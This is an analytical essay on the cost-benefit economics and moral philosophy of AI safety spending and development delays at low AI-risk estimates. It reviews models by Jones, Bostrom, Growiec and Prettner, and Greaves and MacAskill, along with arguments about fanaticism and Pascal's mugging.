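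Shulman and Thornley's assumptions about the whole package suggest roughly how much AI risk they would expect the AI component to remove. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about 5% of the decade's total risk, and a cut of 0.5 points is about 27%. If the AI component removed 27% of AI risk, it would pass at a hundredth of Ord's figure on either set of inputs. If it removed only 5%, it would narrowly fail on the central inputs and clearly fail on the cautious ones. So AI spending might be worthwhile at a level of risk where the full package is not, because it is so much cheaper. But the $10 billion figure is a guess, which Shulman and Thornley give in one sentence of a footnote.

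This test is much stricter than the worldwide calculation, in which the hypothetical $10 billion programme broke even at a risk of about 0.0012%. Here, a programme that costs the same and also removes 1% of AI risk breaks even at about 1.5% per century on the cautious inputs and 0.6% on the central ones. The gap is mostly because the US government counts only its own citizens, who are 4% of humanity, and only the risk in a single decade. Governments that shared the cost could justify spending more. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but not for a coalition.

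Several of the simplifications matter more for AI than for the other two hazards. Ord's estimate includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and the test counts these as mass deaths. On the other hand, the test assumes that five-ninths of Americans die, when extinction would kill them all. Spreading the risk evenly over ten decades also understates the benefit if the danger is greatest in the next few years, as many people in the field now believe. The calculation also ignores smaller disasters. A critic who divides the probability of catastrophe by a hundred has given no reason to do the same for an AI accident that kills 10,000 people, and some of the same research might prevent both.

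### When the first dollar is not worth spending

Jones calculates the best budget rather than testing whether a given budget passes a cost-benefit test. In this model, the best budget shrinks as the risk falls and drops to zero once the risk is low enough.

A typical person has income y and faces a single danger of extinction at the end of a period of T years. Spending x on safety leaves y − x for consumption and lowers the probability of extinction, written δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise

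u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety costs exactly as much as it gains:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × βV

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition can be rearranged as

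s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The last term, v, is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. It is about 180, because remaining life is valued at $10 million and an average American consumes $56,000 in a year. The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests η is at least 0.01. With η at 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the country should spend almost 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

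If η stayed fixed, spending would fall in proportion to the risk and never reach zero. It would be about 0.18% of income at a risk of 0.1%, and 0.018% at a risk of 0.01%, which for the United States is about $5 billion a year. In slides from July 2025, Jones sets the risk at 0.1% and η at 0.1, and gets the same 1.8%, because the assumed effect of spending is ten times greater and offsets the tenfold lower risk.

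The full model replaces the fixed η with a curve based on Jones's two assumptions about effectiveness, that half of the risk is removable and that spending a year's national income would eliminate half of that removable risk. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years if the risk is 1%, 8.3% if it is 0.5% and zero if it is 0.1%.

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero if effectiveness multiplied by willingness to pay is below 1. Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that one year's income would eliminate, multiplied by the number of years, which gives 0.5 × 10 = 5. Willingness to pay is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk. Jones lowers v from 180 to about 120 because people will have fewer years left to live when the danger arrives, so willingness to pay is 1% × 120 × ½ = 0.6 of a year's income. The product is 3 at the baseline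 risk of 1%, and it falls in proportion to the risk, reaching 1 when the risk is about 0.33%. The figure of 5 approximates 6.9, and the exact version of the condition lowers the cut-off to about 0.24%. The model therefore stops recommending any spending at a risk of roughly 0.3%, about a third of the baseline.

The spending figures look too high. Spending 15.8% of income a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, but people would pay only 0.6 of a year's income to eliminate the removable risk. The recommended programme removes two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 of a year's income, or a quarter of the cost. The model seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If the cost included all ten years, the first dollar spent at a 1% risk would return about 42 cents, and no spending would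 be justified until the risk reached about 2.4%. The slides use the same formula. Jones's opening estimate avoids this problem. It takes the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk and spreads the payment over two decades, which comes to about 5% of income a year. But it assumes that the payment removes the whole risk.

The same doubt applies to the simulations. Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk at random from between 0 and 2% and also varying the effect of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33% of runs. The runs are also weak evidence about the critics' position, because only one in 20 had a risk below 0.1% and only one in 200 had a risk below 0.01%.

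### How much the first dollar achieves

The risk level below which spending should stop, whether 0.3%, 2.4% or far lower, depends on what the first dollar achieves. On Jones's baseline curve, it achieves very little. Spending $10 billion, about 0.036% of a year's US output, would remove about 0.012% of AI risk. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI budget would have to remove 0.15% of the risk to pass their cautious test at Ord's level. If Jones is right about effectiveness, the budget falls short by a factor of about 12, even at Ord's estimate of the risk.

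A smooth curve of this kind suits activities where early spending is much like later spending, such as building flood walls along a uniform coast. Early spending may achieve more in a small, neglected field, where the first researchers can look for the most common failures and the first dangerous-capability tests may reveal problems that no one had checked for. If such work is cheap and useful, the true curve falls steeply at the start and then flattens out, and there can be a good case for spending $10 billion even when there is none for $1 trillion.

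For Jones's model to start recommending spending at a risk of 0.01%, the first dollar would have to be about 24 times as effective as in the baseline, or about 240 times if the model should count the cost of all ten years. Existing estimates differ by more than that. Sempere's median estimate of how effective a dollar has been is about 3,000 times Jones's assumption. At a risk of 0.1%, Jones's model recommends spending nothing, but a $10 billion programme that removed 1% of the risk would be worth about $22 billion to Americans, by Jones's own valuation of their lives. At 0.01%, the same programme would be worth $2.2 billion and would fail the cost-benefit test.

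None of this shows that the real curve is steep. It might be flat at first and steeper later if nobody can yet study systems like the dangerous ones.

### Paying for certainty

Growiec and Prettner consider a world in which AI has taken over all the important decisions. If its goals match human interests and continue to match them, the economy grows by between 5% and 40% a year. If not, humanity dies out. They calculate the share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to guarantee the good outcome.

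With 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The same formula gives about 19% for a 1% chance and about 2% for a 0.1% chance, so willingness to pay falls more slowly than the risk at first and then roughly in proportion to it. Such large sacrifices sound less strange in an economy growing this fast, because someone who gives up a quarter of their consumption is only about a year behind where they would otherwise have been.

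Growiec and Prettner also say that people would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even on the lowest expert estimates, including LeCun's, which is below 0.01%. But their calculation uses a much higher risk of about 2%, made up of a 1% chance of extinction as soon as AI takes over and a further 1% chance 50 years later. The illustrative scenario they match to LeCun's view includes those two figures, but it also gives only a 50% chance that such powerful AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over. Multiplied together, these give an overall risk of about 0.01%, some 200 times lower than 2%.

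The 10% therefore applies to people who already know that a takeover has happened. For people who don't, willingness to pay should be smaller by roughly the same factor of 200. Growiec and Prettner's results for this case start at 12% of consumption and reach 25% with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. Dividing by 200 gives about 0.06% and 0.13%. That is still tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide, which is a lot for a risk of one in 10,000.

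The figure is also for removing the risk completely. The calculation has no term for how well spending works, so it gives an upper limit, the value of a perfect solution. A programme that removed 1% of the risk would be worth about 1% as much. At an overall risk of 0.01%, such a programme would be worth between $500 million and $1 billion a year to the whole world. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but a high willingness to pay is evidence of that only if there are effective ways to spend the money.

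### The least certain input

None of the three studies measures what spending achieves. Shulman and Thornley support their figure with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds, all consistent with what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it is if the risk is 1.85%, because about 18 worlds in every 1,000 would then face a catastrophe. If the risk is a hundred times lower, fewer than one world in 5,000 would face one, so no package could prevent a catastrophe in one in 1,000. Accepting their claim therefore requires rejecting the critics' lower estimates.

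Jones tests a wide range of values for the effect of spending but cites no data for any of them. The July 2025 slides end with a list of open questions, including how much the world currently spends on reducing AI risk and what evidence there is that the spending works. Growiec and Prettner's April 2026 paper does not address the question of evidence. There is still no estimate of effectiveness that a government analyst would recognise as evidence comparable to the wage studies behind the value of a statistical life.

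Current spending is easier to estimate, and it has changed quickly. Ord put it at between $10 million and $50 million in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Growiec and Prettner still rely on a figure of about $50 million for that year and a count of about 400 researchers in 2022. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone gave about $29 million to AI work, 86% of its $34 million total, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. For 2026, the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts $20 million to $40 million from that fund and $100 million from Macroscopic. It also forecasts about $350 million from Longview, another large funder, by doubling the first-half growth in Longview's published total. Together these three would give nearly $500 million, though some of the money may go to other causes. The sum leaves out Coefficient Giving, the largest funder,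 and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Shulman and Thornley's AI budget is $1 billion a year, so private donors may soon be giving as much as the programme they proposed for the US government. This is still only a few thousandths of 1% of American output, and on Jones's curve it barely differs from spending nothing. But if the case for AI safety at low levels of risk depends on cheap early discoveries, donors may already be funding many of them. The value of another $1 billion a year from a government would then depend on what the next projects could achieve. At an AI risk of 0.1% per century, ten years of such funding would have to remove between 6% and 15% of the risk that remained after everyone else's work to justify its cost.

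## Slowing or stopping AI: measures with large costs

Safety research costs little by government standards, but a delay forgoes whatever AI would have achieved in the meantime. Suppose AI would raise growth in the world economy from 2% to 10% a year. With output at about $100 trillion, a one-year delay would forgo about $8 trillion in the first year, 800 times the cost of the hypothetical $10 billion programme. The economy would then stay about 7% smaller than it would have been without the delay. People would also die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. These losses are the same at any level of AI risk, so a tenfold lower risk estimate can leave research worth its cost but make a delay do more harm than good.

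### The largest gamble worth taking

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for growth of 10% a year. If the risk is below this cut-off, using AI is better than never using it. The cut-off depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. The cut-offs come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

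| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The talk slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) summarise the findings as 33% for logarithmic utility, 2% or less for a coefficient of 2 or 3, and 25% if AI also halves mortality. In the working paper, "2% or less" holds only for a coefficient of 3.

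With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit however rich people already are. Growth of 10% doubles living standards about every seven years, so the benefits keep accumulating, and a one in three chance of extinction can seem worth accepting. With a coefficient of 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, and the average American has already reached 86% or 92% of it, respectively. Even infinite wealth could add little, and ordinary growth would eventually supply part of that.

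This limit does not apply to longer lives. In Jones's example, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer or heart disease may reasonably accept a one in four chance of dying from AI instead.

If AI brings only growth, cautious people should reject it at Ord's risk estimate of 10%, which is above their cut-offs, but accept it at 1%, which is below every cut-off in the table. If AI also halves the death rate, they should accept it even at 10%. But the model only compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones notes that waiting may be best if safety work can lower the risk, so a 1% risk counts against a permanent ban but doesn't rule out a delay.

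A simpler version of the model lets the risk build up for as long as people use the AI. They should stop once a year of life is worth more years of consumption than the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Jones puts the value of a year of life today at six years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, the ratio is 10, and people with logarithmic utility should run the AI for 40 years, raising consumption 55-fold and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. Doubling the risk to 2% a year lowers the ratio to 5, so they should never start.

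### When almost no risk is tolerable

Growiec and Prettner reach much lower limits. They ask what risk of immediate extinction a government acting for everyone should accept if a successful AI takeover would bring 30% annual growth. The second column below gives their answers at a 3% discount rate. The other two columns use their formula to show how much these limits depend on the value of life.

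| Risk aversion | Tolerable risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk if that value is 6, as in Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 (preferred) | 0.28% | about 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | about 47,000 | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner's text gives 0.0028% for the preferred case, but the correct figure is 0.28%. Their table lists it as 0.0028, and the table's entries are probabilities, not percentages (the logarithmic entry is 0.45). Their formula also gives 0.28%.

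At that limit, a tenth of Ord's estimate (1%) is still too dangerous, but a hundredth (0.1%) is acceptable. With a coefficient of 2, the limit falls to about one in 87,000. A risk of 0.1% is about 87 times that limit, so even an estimate a hundred times lower than Ord's would not justify building the technology.

The last two columns give a reason to doubt this result. Growiec and Prettner set well-being at zero at subsistence consumption, and their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With a coefficient of 1.5, people would already enjoy more than 99% of the greatest possible well-being, leaving AI almost nothing to add. With Jones's value of six years of consumption, which comes from the value of a statistical life, their formula gives a maximum tolerable risk of 16% or 8%. Their near-zero limits therefore depend mainly on how they measure consumption.

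The case for slowing or stopping AI also depends on whose caution should count. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones warns that entrepreneurs designing AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. People in poor countries may also accept more risk, since extra income is worth more to them. A few company leaders could therefore take risks that most people would refuse, and a ban chosen by rich countries could block development that people in poorer countries would want despite the danger.

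### What a one-year delay has to achieve

A delay saves lives overall only if it lowers AI risk enough to offset the deaths that AI would have prevented without the delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The calculation below assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, that every life counts equally, and that without the delay AI would prevent a given share of each year's deaths. It leaves out economic growth, future generations and the chance that the delay backfires.

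If AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay must cut the risk by 0.76 percentage points (62 million annual deaths ÷ 8.2 billion people) to save as many lives as it loses. The last three columns show what share of the risk the delay must remove.

| Deaths AI would prevent | Cut needed | If AI risk is 10% | If AI risk is 1% | If AI risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 points | 7.6% | 76% | impossible |
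| Half | 0.38 points | 3.8% | 38% | impossible |
| One in ten | 0.076 points | 0.8% | 7.6% | 76% |

If the cures took another ten years to develop after the AI arrived, the loss from a one-year delay would be about the same, because the cures would still come a year later.

At Ord's level of risk, a year's delay is worthwhile on this count if it removes about 4% of the risk, even if AI would halve the death rate. At a tenth of that level, the delay must remove more than a third of the risk, which would be hard to do in one year. At a hundredth, no delay can be worthwhile on this count unless AI would do little for medicine. By contrast, the hypothetical $10 billion research programme still passed the worldwide cost-benefit test at a risk of 0.1%.

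Counting years of life instead of lives can make delay look better. If each person saved by new medicine would gain ten years and each victim of extinction would lose forty, the required cuts in risk fall to a quarter of those in the table. But if AI would end ageing, someone who died during the delay would lose as many years as a victim of extinction.

Delay could also leave humanity exposed for longer to other catastrophes that AI might help to prevent. On Ord's figures, hazards other than AI carry a risk of about 7% over a century, or roughly 0.08 percentage points a year. If AI would remove all of that risk, a one-year delay would have to cut AI risk by about 0.08 points to leave humanity's overall chance of survival unchanged. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which weighs the danger of deploying AI against the danger of waiting, found that a risk of a few percent could easily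 be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should take larger gambles.

### How long to wait

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would be better than never launching it as long as the risk of death was below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

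The best time to launch depends on how quickly safety work lowers the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting is better as long as the risk falls faster than people die. At a 20% risk, the best delay is about eight months if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and 2.6 years if it removes half. At a 1% risk, launching immediately is best in the model unless safety work removes more than about 90% of the remaining risk each year.

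Those recommendations put too much weight on speed when the delay would be short. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year because people have an average of 40 years left to live, but the actual figure is about one in 130. With the actual death rate, waiting at a 1% risk becomes worthwhile once safety work removes a little over half of the remaining risk each year, which is still very fast progress.

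*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden 2024) adds a six-month pause to Jones's model. Houlden assumes that the pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and that successful AI brings 30% growth. In most cases tried, the pause reduces welfare. It helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. More cautious people would run the AI for only a few years, so a slightly lower annual risk helps them less. A correction in August 2025 changed a related result, and with the new code Houlden finds that some longer pauses are worthwhile.

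Defenders of delay object that Bostrom's calculation counts too narrow a range of interests. One commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a remote chance of immortality, and that humanity might then have died out long ago. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and rejects Bostrom's paper as a case for it.

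Bostrom replied that the analysis covers one part of a more complex moral view and shouldn't be treated as the whole. Concern for relatives could also favor either choice, since people who would wait for their children's sake might hurry for their parents'. These replies support treating the calculation as one consideration among several, but not as a sufficient reason to launch.

Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a coefficient of 3, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 27% to 91%, because longer lives benefit every later generation and increase the population.

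### Short waits and the 2026 pacing proposals

Most proposals now under discussion are for shorter delays. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also includes outside testing and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

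If the wait postponed every medical benefit of AI by the same 60 to 90 days, and AI would halve the death rate, the delay would allow 5 to 8 million deaths. To offset them, the wait would have to cut AI risk by 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points, which is less than 1% of a 10% risk and 6% to 9% of a 1% risk, but most of a 0.1% risk. The death toll might be much lower, because medical researchers could keep using existing models during the wait. However, if each new generation of models required its own wait, the deaths would add up.

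Bostrom's more detailed model supports a short pause once a powerful system exists but before it is widely used. Researchers can then test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, so safety work should advance unusually fast. If such a system were available now, the best choice under the model would be no pause at a 1% risk, a pause of 3.6 months at 5%, and a pause of 1.3 years at 20%.

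That answer changes if developers don't know the risk and have to learn it from tests. In the same scenario, developers following the best policy wait 1.4 years on average even when the true risk is 1%. A fair objection is that Bostrom's developers start out very pessimistic. They treat seven risk levels from 1% to 99% as equally likely, for an average of 50%. Still, a low estimate is a weaker reason to skip the wait if nobody has tested the system.

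Slowing development is only one way to get more safety work done. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers, along with a monthly limit on risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that can take computing power for safety from its customers or the research that makes its models stronger. Slowing that research gives safety work more time but also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

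If safety researchers get computing power that would otherwise go to customers, and get more of it early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from a lower starting risk of 25% to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best policy Gan tested that also slows development. The starting risks are assumptions and are far above the critics' figures. But the accumulated hazard falls by nearly half in both cases, so on the same assumptions a 1% risk would fall to about 0.5%.

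Gan's results sometimes favour slowing development, rather than taking computing power from customers, to free up computing power for extra safety work. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. With a share that large, slowing development would sacrifice less. Taking the computing power from customers would not delay new capabilities, but it could still slow medical progress if hospitals and laboratories were among the customers who lost access.

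## Vast futures, tiny probabilities and the problem of fanaticism

If only people alive today count, the case for AI safety work weakens as the estimate of AI risk falls. Bentham's Bulldog uses an argument that avoids this weakness by counting everyone who might ever live.

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* contains the best-known version of the argument. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and Bostrom assumes that at least a billion people could live on it at any one time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives if each lasts a century. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) therefore saves 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as an action that saves a million people.

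This is the cautious version, in which humanity never leaves the Earth. If people settle space and future minds run on computers, Bostrom estimates the potential at 10⁵² lives or more. He says that even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰, ten billion times more. An error that large doesn't change the conclusion, so an AI risk estimate that is a hundred times too high wouldn't change it either.

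### What the argument assumes

The argument requires the expected future population to be very large, which is possible even if a large population is unlikely. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They point out that a 0.01% chance of humans filling the Milky Way would by itself add 10³² lives to the expected total. The expected population is therefore enormous even for someone who thinks space settlement is very unlikely. The argument relies on two small probabilities, the chance that an action prevents a catastrophe and the chance that the future is vast. The calculation also ignores later catastrophes that might destroy that future.

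The argument also depends on a view about people who do not yet exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war that kills everyone prevents all later generations from living. Bostrom similarly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists.

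Anyone who thinks nothing is lost when happy people are never born will reject the argument from vast futures, as will anyone who discounts future well-being simply because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a billion years of steady well-being are worth about as much as the next 100 years without discounting. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument, though most moral philosophers oppose such discounting.

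They think the case for preventing AI takeover depends less on disputes about the value of creating future people than the case for preventing extinction does. A civilisation run by AI might spread widely and contain huge numbers of beings, human or digital, whose lives could go well or badly. Someone can care whether those lives go well without believing that it is good to create extra happy people. This reply doesn't cover an AI catastrophe that leaves no conscious beings.

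Finally, the argument multiplies value by probability without limit, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a trillion trillion lives counts for as much as saving a trillion lives for certain. Most of the philosophical dispute concerns this step.

### An estimate that starts at 0.1%

Greaves and MacAskill concede most of what the critics want when they apply the argument to AI. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, a hundredth of Ord's figure. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would reduce that chance by at least 1% of its value. This lowers the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, which works out to one in a trillion for each $100. They compare this with malaria nets, which they credit with saving a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

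| People counted | Expected number | Lives saved per $100 of AI spending | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
| Low estimate | 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
| Restricted estimate: humanity stays on Earth for about a million years | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 4,000 times as many |
| Only people alive today | 8.2 billion | 0.008 | about a third as many |

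The last row is not in the paper, but it shows how much the result depends on future people. If only present people count, the programme costs about $12,000 per life saved, which is more than malaria nets cost. It matches nets once the total reaches 25 billion people, or about two and a half centuries at 10 billion lives per century. So at a risk of 0.1%, AI safety can be a better use of money than nets without an astronomically long future. If the risk is another hundred times lower, the total must reach 2.5 trillion people, or 25,000 years.

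The case can still fail. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which the future holds 10¹⁴ people, the risk is 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of it. Spending $100 then saves 0.001 lives, fewer than spending it on nets would. They consider this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree. Thorstad suggests that the probability might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰. If $1 billion still removed 1% of the risk, AI spending would save far fewer lives than nets on the restricted estimate of future population, but far more on the main one, at 100,000 lives per $100. The case therefore survives estimates that low only if we give weight to space settlement or digital minds.

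The paper acknowledges that it has no hard evidence for the 1% effectiveness figure. It also describes a field in which the only major foundation with a focus on AI spent under $30 million a year on it. It leaves open whether its conclusion would still hold if the world already devoted a tenth of its output to such work.

### Fanaticism and ordinary caution

Multiplying probabilities by values without limit leads to fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines this as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a gamble with probability ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. If gambles are ranked by expected value, V only has to exceed v ÷ ε. For instance, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving more than 10²⁶ lives would be better than certainly saving a million.

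Ordinary caution is different from fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a woman with a slight cough who skips her mother's birthday party because she might have COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. The cough is probably an allergy, so she is probably disappointing her mother for nothing, but she may still be right to stay away. Greaves and MacAskill mention cyclists who wear a helmet on a 35-mile ride, even though the risk of dying is about one in a million.

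Without being a fanatic, a person can wear a helmet to guard against a one in a million risk and still refuse to give up anything for a one in 10³⁰ chance. Fanaticism rules out any such cutoff, however low. A defence of AI safety spending might rely only on probabilities above the cutoff, as Greaves and MacAskill suggest their own argument does for society as a whole.

### Mugged by the future

Pascal's mugging shows why many people want such a line. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. If you maximise expected value, the stranger can get your wallet by raising the offer high enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, coined the name in 2007. Bostrom later turned the idea into a dialogue featuring the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who had argued that even a small chance of heaven justifies a religious life.

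One reply is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows. If its credibility falls faster than the reward rises, the stranger can't make the offer worth accepting by promising more. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* blocks this reply by taking the reward from published research on existential risk, including Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives.

In Balfour's dialogue, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger says that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to keep its electricity on, so buying the stranger a pint would save humanity. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real and the brewery story one in a million, so the probability that both are true is 10⁻¹⁵. Multiplying this by 10¹⁶ lives gives an expected ten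 lives saved for the price of a pint.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. The pint is then worth a tenth of a life. At the dialogue's figure of 20,000 days per life, that is 2,000 days (the stranger says 200), which is still a good trade.

The stranger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem even without a mugger, because every action has some minute chance of causing or preventing the end of humanity. Driving to one supermarket might mean colliding with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The other supermarket has bright orange packaging, which might make some future leader slightly more aggressive. Pascal hopes these possibilities cancel out, but they are very unlikely to cancel exactly, and when 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the smallest difference outweighs the price and quality of the groceries.

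Greaves and MacAskill have a partial answer. People choosing between shops have no idea which choice is safer, so the remote effects plausibly do cancel in expectation. Money for AI safety research is meant to prevent a catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to say that the research is just as likely to cause one. This distinguishes funding research from choosing a shop, but it doesn't resolve the case of the pint, because the stranger has told Pascal what the £2 will do and Pascal has no equally good account of how buying a beer would doom humanity.

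### Fifty thousand small trades

Most people want to say that Pascal should keep the money, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to say so consistently. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. Each later deal multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

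| Deal | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each deal looks much better than the one before, since it offers ten times as much life for a 0.1% lower chance of getting it. But someone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies that night. The same problem arises if the deals offer lives saved instead of years lived.

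Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. The first is recklessness, their name for something very close to fanaticism, which accepts that the last deal is better than the first. The second is timidity, which holds that at some point in the sequence no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability. The third is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each deal could then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. But someone who prefers each deal to the one before, and also prefers the first to the last, could pay a small fee for every trade and end up poorer with the ticket they started with.

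Timidity can require rejecting a clear improvement, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 people if a raffle ticket wins, and the ticket has a 10% chance of winning. A timid person might refuse to swap this for a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. Now suppose the machine is changed so that a win normally saves 10,000 people, but in one win out of 100 the machine malfunctions and saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. A second change raises the normal number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 such changes, a win saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if the machine malfunctions. This is a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number, which the timid person refused. To be consistent, that person has to reject at least one of the changes, although each multiplies the number normally saved by ten and saves only one fewer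 person in a malfunction.

Recklessness has its own problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 lives saved if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Every possible result is finite, but the expected value is infinite, so a person who maximises expected lives saved would give back whatever they won to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that on every reckless view, some gamble is better than every result it can produce, unless the view allows one option to be worse than another even though it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

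Reckless people will also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that is almost certain that infinite value is unattainable, and is right. It could build a utopia, but if its members are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything looking for the infinite good, and keep looking for as long as any doubt remains.

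Doubting fanaticism may not be enough to avoid it. Suppose people handle uncertainty about morality as they handle uncertainty about facts, by giving each moral theory a weight. Their overall measure of value is then

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where each uᵢ is one theory's measure of value and each weight αᵢ is positive. If even one of the measures grows without limit, u does too, and the person has to act recklessly despite thinking that recklessness is probably a mistake. Beckstead and Thomas note that someone could avoid this by simply following the theory they find most likely, or that the result might itself be a reason not to combine theories in this way.

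### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson defends fanaticism in an extreme case. A donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity and save one life for certain, or fund research into a strange form of matter that might one day support infinitely many happy minds. The chance that the research donation makes the difference could be one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds it counterintuitive to choose the research but argues that every alternative to fanaticism is worse.

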